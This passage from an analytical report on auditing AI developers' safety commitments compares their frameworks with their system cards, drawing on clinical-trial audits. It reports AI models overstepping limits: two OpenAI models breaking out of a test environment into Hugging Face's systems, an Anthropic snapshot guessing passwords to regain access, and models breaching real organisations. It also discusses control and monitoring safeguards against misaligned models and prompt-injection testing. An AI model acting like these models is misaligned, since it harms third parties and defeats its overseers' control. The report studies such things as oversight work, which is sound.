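The sheet should have one line for the score, coded as reported, and another for the limit. The code for the limit depends on the framework's scope. xAI wrote that the framework covered "AI models such as Grok" and applied the limit to "system deployment", with no exception for coding models. Grok Code Fast 1 is a Grok model and xAI deployed it, so the limit applied. The "may utilize" wording helps xAI's case a little, as does a passage allowing that the benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risk shown by a benchmark. If xAI had cited that passage in the card and explained why it applied, the code would be a declared change. xAI explained why it was not worried but did not say it was departing from a rule, so the best code is a silent change.

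Different wording would have led to different codes:

| Scope of the limit | Code for Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|
| As published in August 2025 | Silent change |
| The same, with the card citing the benefits passage (invented) | Declared change |
| General-purpose assistants only (invented) | Not relevant, though a coder could argue that xAI expected some general use |
| Models "not currently in development", as in xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) from February | Too vague, because outsiders don't know when development began |

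A coder could reasonably accept xAI's explanation as a declaration, since the company published an embarrassing number in its own table. The sheet should therefore include both coders' original codes.

Grok 4.1 is easier to code: 49% is less than half, so xAI kept its promise. But if we treat MASK's 1,000 questions as a sample of similar questions the model might face, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the true rate could be from 46% to 52%. xAI did not report a margin of error or include one in its limit. The auditor should code the promise as kept and note how narrowly.

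The later scores are much better, and part of the improvement may be real, but xAI changed the test twice. It explained one change, MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible, and the 71.9% may have been too harsh if much of it came from a coding model playing the role it was given. To show whether it was, xAI would need to publish the same model's scores under both grading methods.

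By then xAI had dropped the limit. It had kept the limit, word for word, in the framework it wrote in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53, and had not added an exception for coding models in the four months since Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains no numerical limit and names no benchmark, including MASK. In the Grok 4.5 card, the company called the honesty score a release indicator, not a pass/fail test. An auditor can still check that xAI reports something about honesty, but no longer has a number to check it against.

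Keeping the promise would not have shown that a model was safe, either. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of an AI system catastrophically pursuing the wrong goals. The promised limit of one lie in two questions is also very generous.

### Why the audit records discrepancies and not motives

COMPare's letters listed what was missing or new without commenting on why. There is more reason to do the same with AI developers, because outsiders know even less about what happened inside the company. xAI's staff may have believed that a limit on lying was pointless for a coding tool. The people who wrote the card may not have had the six-day-old framework in mind, or somebody may have noticed the problem and decided to release the model anyway. All three explanations fit the published documents. Printing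 the 71.9% is evidence that xAI wasn't trying to hide it, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

An accusation of bad faith would also lead the company to defend its honesty instead of explaining the discrepancy, and outsiders can check only the explanation.

The auditor can partly check whether the changes tend to flatter the developer, without guessing at motives, by adding a column for whether each change makes the model look safer, less safe or neither. Not all of xAI's changes went in its favour. In the Grok 4.1 card, it disclosed that earlier tests of whether its models refuse harmful requests had mistakenly used only English prompts. It then reported results in six languages, in which Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of harmful requests, compared with 0% for Grok Code Fast 1 under the old method. If a developer declared its unflattering changes but not its flattering ones, that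 pattern would be worth reporting, though an auditor would need many releases to establish it.

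## Discrepancies that outsiders have reported

Journalists, campaigners and former employees have found gaps between what AI developers promised and what they published. Although these outsiders did not use a coding sheet, most of their cases fit one of the five codes. The clearest case is still that of xAI's coding model, which exceeded the company's own limit on lying. Most of the others concern OpenAI and Google.

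### Reports that came late or not at all

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no system card with the model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised such reports three times. In July 2023 it told the White House that it would publish one for every major release more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were to include "the safety evaluations conducted", as far as it could responsibly publish them. Google made similar promises in the G7's voluntary code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

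Google did not claim that the White House pledge excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro, and such a claim would have been hard to defend because its own marketing put the model ahead of its rivals. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published a model card when Nolan and Kahn's article came out on 9 April. It published one in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

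An auditor who checked on 9 April would have coded the report as omitted, while one who allowed 30 days would have coded it as published. Neither could have said that Google missed a deadline, because the pledges that Nolan and Kahn quote don't set one. To account for this, the auditor can record the number of days between release and report in a separate column.

Google also did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. At Seoul, companies had promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" help assess risks. Google could have kept that promise by replying that nobody outside the company had taken part. But an unanswered question from a reporter is weaker evidence than a gap in a published card, so the auditor should code this promise from the card.

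OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in early 2025 and published its system card weeks later. When it updated its Preparedness Framework that April, OpenAI said that it would "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release" and named six releases for which it had already done so. It had been late for at least two of them, deep research and GPT-4o, whose card came out nearly three months after the model. The new promise is still better than the older ones because it specifies a time point, so since April 2025 an auditor has been able to code a late OpenAI report as a departure from the plan.

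That promise covers only "frontier" models. Goldman and Kahn report that in the same week OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model. In its framework, OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term, and it leaves unclear cases to its own Safety Advisory Group. GPT-4.1 may well have fallen short of the frontier, but outsiders have no definition to check that against, so the case is best coded as "too vague". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that companies use technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse for not publishing evaluations of powerful new models.

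Without a safety report from OpenAI, some outsiders ran their own tests of GPT-4.1. According to CyberScoop, the red-teaming company SplxAI found that the model was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, and its test did not cover catastrophic dangers. But customers might have expected a safety report to include this kind of result.

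### Missing scores and untested versions

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to maintain a public scorecard showing a model's risk level in each category, before and after safeguards. When it released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it wrote only that the model did not score above "Medium" in any category, so readers could not tell whether a given category was Low or Medium.

Archived copies of OpenAI's page on GPT-4o show that the company added a section called "Risk Scorecard" between 24 and 26 July. It gave a single overall rating of medium instead of the promised rating for each category. The section was dated 8 May, perhaps because OpenAI meant the date of the assessment. Without the archive, an auditor would have concluded that readers had seen the scorecard since before the launch.

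In early August, OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card with the rating for each category. Outsiders had complained that the ratings were missing, but nobody outside the company knows whether the complaints made a difference. An auditor would have coded the July version as a "silent change", because the scorecard OpenAI published was not the one it had promised. After the August release, the final code would be "reported late".

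Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, raised a more difficult case, the testing of fine-tuned models. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argued that companies underestimate the risk if they don't test versions specially trained for a dangerous ability, such as designing bioweapons. He praised OpenAI as the only company that had committed to these tests, but after reviewing its public reports, he wrote that it was "not clear" that OpenAI was following through.

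Adler claimed only that he couldn't find the evidence. An auditor could check each card and code an omission wherever OpenAI neither reported the promised test nor explained its absence. That code would mean that the result was missing, not that OpenAI had skipped the test. One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on release day, because people later build better tools around it. Adler agreed that the tools matter but said companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

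Adler criticised OpenAI's April 2025 framework for dropping the requirement, but the framework kept a narrower commitment. OpenAI's tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of the model, which may mean training it further "if the weights will be released", so that anyone can download and modify it.

OpenAI appears to have kept this narrower promise. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before the company released the model's weights. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below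 its High threshold in both areas.

METR (2025) reviewed the method and sent OpenAI 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited these to changes it could make within 14 business days, and the review left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks. But an auditor could code the promise as "reported" without much hesitation, because the promise had a clear trigger, OpenAI published the test, and an outside organisation examined the method.

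Developers sometimes report test results from a different version of a model than the one they release. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as Roon, who acknowledged that some of o1's benchmark scores came from an earlier checkpoint. Roon said the released version should be better than the one OpenAI had tested on a machine-learning benchmark, and that he wasn't sure why the company hadn't communicated this more clearly. If he was right, the published score understated what customers could do with o1. An auditor would code this as a silent change if OpenAI had promised to test the released version, but people who followed the company closely disagreed about whether it had made that promise in its 2023 framework.

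### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer about hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published any.

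Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run "additional safety evaluations" and that these showed the launch was safe. The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that for seven days Google had pointed people to tests of its predecessor.

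The timing makes this plausible, but it is an inference. The two ARC-AGI-2 scores don't settle it either, because one comes from a mode that thinks for longer and the other from the ordinary model. But Google can't easily argue that the update was too small to trigger new tests. It called the update "a major upgrade" in its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, and had published a separate card for an earlier version of the mode, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*.

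An auditor would record two items for this case. In its framework, Google promised to run new tests, and it did so if its second reply was accurate, which outsiders cannot check. In its pledges to governments, Google promised to publish results, and as of 12 February it had published none for the updated version. The auditor would code the second item as an omission and print Google's replies beside it. Google could have avoided the argument by publishing a short card on the day of release with what it said in both replies and the results of the additional tests.

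### OpenAI's reading of its own rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed all the thresholds on three hacking benchmarks, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached that level.

For a model at that level, the Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". The fear is that a model that is good at hacking and works against its developers could disable the controls meant to contain it inside OpenAI.

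OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors all internal use of Codex with the company's standard tools. But the system reviews the model's actions only after they have happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for its safeguards report on such risks. It then added a note saying that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but also that it had no robust tests for it and was relying on substitutes.

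The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the California law that requires developers to follow their frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" that it had complied. The company said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in the substitute tests and that its internal experts agreed. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release rather than in the card.

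Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Adler and Zvi thought the same, according to Gallagher. Zvi accepted some of the card, though, and called OpenAI's biology rating an "easy call" in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

The framework gives OpenAI some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the relevant row of its table, but in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI can argue that each safeguard exists to address the risk beside it, so without autonomy there is no risk to guard against. The framework also instructs staff to identify plausible ways harm could occur before choosing safeguards.

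The critics have the better reading, though, because another table in the same document lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might make to show that it is safe from a misaligned model. So the framework already provided for OpenAI's argument, in a safeguards report with evidence that the Safety Advisory Group would review. OpenAI instead used the argument as a reason for not needing the safeguards at all, at a time when by its own account it could not measure autonomy well.

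An auditor would probably code this as a declared change. OpenAI identified the rule, said what its monitoring could not do, gave its interpretation and promised to rewrite the text, which is much more than xAI did when its coding model exceeded the limit on lying. Some coders would disagree, because OpenAI denies that it changed anything and gives its explanation late in a long card, after saying in the introduction that the release activated "the associated safeguards". A declared change can still be harmful, and if the auditor grades findings by severity, dropping a safeguard against the company's own model should get the highest grade.

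The dispute resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already treated as High in cybersecurity, and the other was unreleased. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said they "clearly" had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The condition OpenAI had read into the rule in February now seemed to be met, so that interpretation no longer helped it much.

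Several experts also thought that the models had reached Critical, the level above High, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. But a model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. This second criterion doesn't depend on the severity of the flaws, though someone would still have to decide whether the attack was new and how well defended Hugging Face was.

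OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. An auditor could not yet have coded the promise to halt, because the company had not said whether the models were Critical.

For its next model, Astra, OpenAI announced monitoring for misalignment and risky actions across all agentic applications, including training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's reasoning and trigger a security response that can interrupt the model. In February the company could only review what a model had already done, so this is an improvement and close to what the critics had asked for. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. It did not say which tests they would run, so an auditor could check only whether the testing took place.

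### Changes that OpenAI declared

The GPT-5.3-Codex card also contains some of the best examples of declared changes. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, and said it had trouble setting up the other six. It stopped reporting the school and college levels of its capture-the-flag test because models had become too good at them. It also said that outside testers had attacked its new filter for hacking requests while the filter was attached to older models, and that newer models might change the results but "likely not significantly". Google also relied on tests of an older model, but OpenAI disclosed in the card that it had done so.

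OpenAI also made one of its tests harder without losing the comparison with older models. The test, called Cyber Range, consists of simulated networks that the model has to attack. OpenAI marked the four new scenarios with asterisks and ran two of the three older models on them as well:

| Model | All 15 scenarios | The 11 older scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 (60%) | 9 (82%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (53%) | 8 (73%) |
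| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 (80%) | 10 (91%) |

The newest model comes first either way, so OpenAI's choice of scenarios did not produce the result. Anyone can check this in a few minutes by counting the passes in the card. However, according to the card, OpenAI fixed a flaw in an older scenario, "Leaked Token", after testing GPT-5.2-Codex. That model passed the scenario and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it, possibly because of the fix.

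Counting also turns up small mistakes in the card. The text credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with solving Leaked Token, but the table credits GPT-5.2-Codex, and the published percentages match the table. The passage on protecting the model from theft still refers to "ChatGPT agent", an earlier product, so OpenAI probably copied it from an older card. Neither mistake affects a conclusion, but an auditor would have to ask OpenAI whether the security measures apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

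### Who does the checking

The Midas Project does the most sustained work of this kind. On its website Watchtower, it tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, and publishes an analysis of each case. The group compares the wording of the promise with what the company released, and sometimes asks the company for an explanation, as it did with Google. Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher who assessed the White House pledges, has built one website that rates companies' safety procedures and another that reviews their claims about safety tests. A few reporters, bloggers, lawyers and former employees do the rest of the checking in their spare time or between other stories.

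These outsiders are a small group and rely on each other. Nolan quotes Johnston and Calvin, and Gallagher cites Zvi and Adler. When four of them agree that OpenAI's rule was clear, that is some evidence that it was, because each can read the framework, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two coders who work separately before comparing their results.

COMPare differed from this work in three ways that affect how discrepancies can be counted. Its team checked every trial that five journals published in six weeks, whereas outside checkers of AI companies mostly write about a release because something looks wrong with it. COMPare also reported the nine of its 67 trials that did not need a letter. By contrast, Gallagher describes "a consistent pattern" of commitments giving way when they conflict with a launch, but doesn't say how often companies kept a commitment when doing so put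 them at a disadvantage. Finally, at least two people checked every COMPare trial, and the project published its coding sheets. The Midas Project publishes its reasoning, so readers can argue with it, but it doesn't publish separate codes from a second person.

The Midas Project is also a campaigning organisation, and Gallagher uses the four companies' failures to argue that outsiders should write the industry's safety standards. Goldacre's team also had a cause, which was to get journals to enforce CONSORT, but their method would have produced evidence against their case if most trials had been fine. A list of violations lacks that safeguard, however careful each entry is.

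The companies' replies can correct mistakes, as COMPare's correspondence with trialists did. In one small example, after publishing Nolan's February article, Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher up and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. But there is no equivalent of a journal's letters page, where the accusation, the reply and any answer to it appear alongside the original paper.

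### How common the discrepancies are

The reported cases, including xAI's, would get these codes:

| Release or promise | Developer | Who raised it | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scorecard, 2024 | OpenAI | Outside commentators | Silent change, later reported |
| o1 checkpoint, 2024 | OpenAI | Users and analysts | Silent change, if the promise covered it |
| Specially trained versions, to April 2025 | OpenAI | Former employee | Omission, card by card |
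| Deep research card, 2025 | OpenAI | Journalists | Reported late |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, 2025 | Google | Journalists | Omission, later reported |
| GPT-4.1 report, 2025 | OpenAI | Journalists | Too vague to code |
| Grok Code Fast 1 limit, 2025 | xAI | Campaign group | Silent change |
| Deep Think update, 2026 | Google | Campaign group | Omission |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, 2026 | OpenAI | Campaign group | Declared change, disputed |

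Six of the nine cases concern OpenAI, but this doesn't show that it is the least reliable developer. Adler could question OpenAI's tests of specially trained versions only because OpenAI had promised such tests, which no other company had done. OpenAI also publishes long cards, which give outsiders more to check, and journalists probably cover it more than most of its rivals. A developer with a vague framework and a two-page card would probably not appear in the table.

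Nobody can calculate a rate from these nine cases, because nobody has counted the releases and promises they came from. Nine problems among 30 releases would be a rate of 30%, but among 300 releases it would be 3%. The list may be missing many discrepancies, because probably nobody checks most system cards line by line against the company's promises. It also leaves out nearly all the promises that companies kept, because outsiders rarely write about those. The first gap would make an estimated rate too low and the second would make it too high, and we can't tell from the list which effect is larger.

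The unit matters as well. COMPare found discrepancies in 87% of trials, although trialists had correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes. GPT-5.3-Codex shows the same effect. The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI will publish the scope of its tests, results in each of the three tracked areas, its reasons for releasing the model and, for a High model, its safeguards. That makes six promises. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires four measures: security controls, safeguards against misuse, safeguards against misalignment, and help for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI covers nine of the ten in the card, and the other is the disputed one. An audit of this one release would therefore report a discrepancy in 100% of releases or in 10% of promises. (Outsiders can confirm only that the card covers the nine, not that the safeguards are good enough.)

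Some organisations have compared developers systematically, but not on whether their system cards contain the promised tests. METR compared the contents of twelve company frameworks, and SaferAI scored the frameworks against its own criteria. The Midas Project (2025) came closer to an audit by examining whether the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul pledges had followed through. The group announced in its press release that they "fell short". It started from a fixed list of companies, so it had a denominator for calculating a failure rate. But it checked whether companies had put risk policies in place, which is an earlier step than checking their system cards.

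We would learn more about how common discrepancies are from even a small audit than from a longer list of violations. Suppose two coders took 30 consecutive releases from several developers, chosen by date alone, and found a discrepancy in 15 of them. If those releases were typical, the true rate would probably lie between about 32% and 68%. This range is wide, but it would rule out the claims that nearly all companies keep their promises and that hardly any do.

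Such an audit would also be the only good way to judge newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. If no one reports a discrepancy in their cards, the developers may have kept their promises, or no one may have checked the cards against those promises.

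## Omissions that this comparison cannot catch

Even if two careful coders checked every release against every promise, they would find only problems with promised tests. A developer that promised ten tests, ran thirty and published only the promised ten would get full marks, whatever the other twenty showed. COMPare had the same limitation, because its team started from published papers and so never checked unpublished trials. Medical researchers have partly closed this gap by finding a second record of the same trials. Outsiders can do something similar for AI models, but the records are patchier.

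### What a list of promises leaves out

The simplest case is a test that the developer never announced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, adds two hacking benchmarks, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. Outsiders know about them because Anthropic published the results. If Anthropic had run a third and left it out because it disliked the result, outsiders could not have found the omission by checking the card against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which names no tests.

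A developer can also repeat a promised test until the result looks good, and an auditor would still code the test as reported. Small differences between runs can change which option looks better. Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions could hijack Opus 5 while it operated a computer, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. In one setting, the attacks succeeded 0.39% of the time without an extra protective filter and 0.43% of the time with it, which makes the filter look slightly harmful. The difference is one success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic rightly called it noise. A less scrupulous developer could have rerun the test and published whichever result favored the filter.

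Models that a company uses internally but never releases are harder still to audit, because system cards normally accompany releases. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 card that an early snapshot of the model, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Readers know this because Anthropic released Opus 5, and it would have had no reason to publish a card if it had shelved the model. On 30 July 2026, six days after that card, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was also unreleased. Comparing cards with promises would not have uncovered either incident.

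Security is the most respectable reason for withholding a result. A developer that published its questions about making a virus more infectious, together with the model's correct answers, would be publishing part of a recipe. Even a bare score could help an attacker by showing which safeguard is weakest. But most of what an auditor needs is harmless: the name of the test, its date, the version of the model, the threshold and whether the model reached it. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that an automated attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. That helps customers judge their exposure and gives criminals nothing to copy. A developer might reasonably hide the existence of a test for a few weeks while it fixes a weakness, but security rarely justifies hiding it for good. (A sealed registration, which a developer opens later, would cover those weeks.)

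Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer withheld information for security or commercial reasons unless the developer says so. Anthropic measures internally how much AI speeds up its own research, and openly says it publishes "limited amounts" of these measures "for competitive reasons". The missing figures still matter because they are part of its evidence that Opus 5 has not crossed its threshold for automated research.

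Developers also drop tests that no longer distinguish between models, usually because every new model gets nearly full marks. If the developer never promised the test in a framework, the test is simply missing from the next card, and an auditor who has only the promises to check against cannot judge whether the reason for dropping it was good.

### The cost of hiding a test

Hiding a clinical trial is hard because the company needs patients, doctors, sites and the approval of an ethics board, and the people involved know that the trial took place. GSK kept the protocol of Study 329 to itself, but it could not have hidden the trial from the staff and patients who took part. An outsider who suspects that a trial is missing can ask people like these.

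An AI evaluation may need only a few engineers and some rented computing power. The 2,800 attempts described above involved no patients, and a developer could probably repeat them within hours. It could then delete the results or keep them inside the company. Some logs would survive, but only staff or auditors with inside access could read them.

Some AI tests do have outside witnesses, because uplift studies need human participants and bug bounties need outside hackers. But these are also the slowest and most expensive tests. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is a sensible way to spend money, but it means a larger share of the evidence comes from tests that the company could rerun or discard without outsiders noticing.

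### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that developers test privately and publish selectively comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. The site measures people's preferences rather than safety, but developers face the same temptation to pick the best result.

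In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests. They also collected contests from the live site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under false names. They found 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, all of Meta's in the month before it released Llama 4. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. The conference version adds that one provider tested 27 private variants and then made only one model public, which ranked second.

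Picking the best of several scores raises the published number even if all the variants are equally good. A model's measured score is its true strength plus some luck in who happened to vote. Singh and colleagues write the measured score of variant k as β̂ₖ and show that, for two or more variants,

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

where E means the average over many repetitions. The only condition is that the scores vary at all. The winner is partly the best variant and partly the luckiest one.

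The size of the gain is in dispute. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because adding variants can only raise the expected maximum. On the Elo scale, which LMArena uses for its own estimate, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of decided votes and a 50-point lead about 57%.

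LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the result. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which means winning just under 52% of votes. It said that even this small gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive, because the luck that helped a variant in testing doesn't carry over to new voters.

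Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, which gives a better idea of the spread. They submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but the experiment was meant to show that a developer can benefit from such noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would on average score two standard deviations, or roughly 22 points, above their average. That is twice LMArena's estimate and less than half the lower of the two simulated ones.

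Real developers test variants that differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, which new votes would not remove. LMArena argues that the purpose of a good benchmark is to help developers find their best model. For a leaderboard this is mostly fair if the developer releases the winning variant, but Singh and colleagues say that the site didn't guarantee this.

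Both sides have an interest in the argument, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena did promise changes. Under its September 2025 policy, it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. But it still lets developers test several variants and shares the results of private tests only with the developer, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently.

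Selection is more worrying in safety testing than on leaderboards. A leaderboard score keeps updating after release, so luck affects it less over time, while a score in a system card is usually a single number that nobody measures again. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 variants because Meta tested them on somebody else's website, but they could not have done so if Meta had run the tests on its own computers.

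### How a second record exposed missing trials

Medicine's best second record of trials comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support a drug application. It submits the methods in advance and the raw data afterwards, and FDA statisticians do their own analysis. The company therefore can't easily leave a failed trial out of the FDA's records, even if it never publishes the results in a journal.

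Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 studies of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each study. They matched articles to studies by drug, dose, number of patients, length and lead investigator. If they found no article, they asked the company, eventually by certified letter with a deadline, before concluding that the study was unpublished. For each published study, they treated the first result reported in the article as its apparent main outcome and compared it with the FDA's verdict on the pre-specified one.

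| FDA's verdict | Studies | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The journals published 51 studies, of which 48 (94%) looked positive, while the FDA considered 38 of 74 (51%) positive. The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues found that the average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals' figure was about a third higher.

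The table also shows how much an audit like COMPare would have missed. With the original protocols, its auditors could have caught the 11 articles that hid a disappointing main result. Nine of those articles left out the pre-specified primary outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. But an auditor who started from papers would have missed the 23 unpublished studies, 22 of which had negative or questionable results. The method would therefore have missed two thirds of the 33 disappointing results that were hidden or misreported. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether authors and companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them.

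A registry reveals some of these omissions, but only if someone registers the trial. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four newer antidepressants. Of the 15 trials that the FDA didn't consider positive, seven (47%) were openly published as such, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were unpublished, and their table gives no registry number for any of them. All 22 trials with a registry number had been published in some form. An auditor who compared the public registries with the journals would probably have missed all six unpublished trials, which only the FDA's files revealed.

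The FDA's files can also be incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that the documents the agency provided on request for six antidepressants lacked the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had not clearly beaten placebo. GSK's public register, a third record besides the publications and the FDA's files, had the figures for four of those trials, but the figures for the other five were still missing.

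### Second records for AI models

For AI models, outsiders have no equivalent of the FDA's reviews, so they have to piece one together from documents written for other purposes.

Cards from rival developers are one source of information that a developer leaves out of its own. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and competitors' models on a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, which it built with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes and other developers. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI published nothing on this, its customers could still read that figure. But the figure comes from a competitor, and Anthropic warns that it tested rivals through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. It also warns that one rival's result is not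 comparable, because some of the attacks came from a contest that targeted that model.

Rival cards can also help check a developer's reason for dropping a benchmark. If the developer says models have mastered it, but other developers' models still score poorly, the benchmark remains informative for at least some models. xAI removed its limit on MASK, a benchmark that measures lying, from its framework in June 2026. Anthropic was still reporting MASK results for Opus 5 a month later, so a developer that wanted to drop the test could hardly claim that the industry had abandoned it.

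Reports by outside evaluators are better evidence when the evaluators publish them separately. METR did so for OpenAI's gpt-oss and included its recommendations, so readers could see which ones OpenAI had declined. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that METR's testing produced findings "consistent with" its own assessment, but readers need METR's own account to judge how consistent they were. Because evaluators depend on developers for early access, they are also unlikely to learn about a test that the company ran alone beforehand, or about a model that it never offered them.

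Employees know about such omissions and sometimes talk about them, as one did about o1's earlier checkpoint. But auditors can't plan around these accounts, which are rare, often come from people with a grievance, and cover only what those people happened to see. An auditor should treat them as leads and look for a document that confirms them.

### Two cards from the same developer

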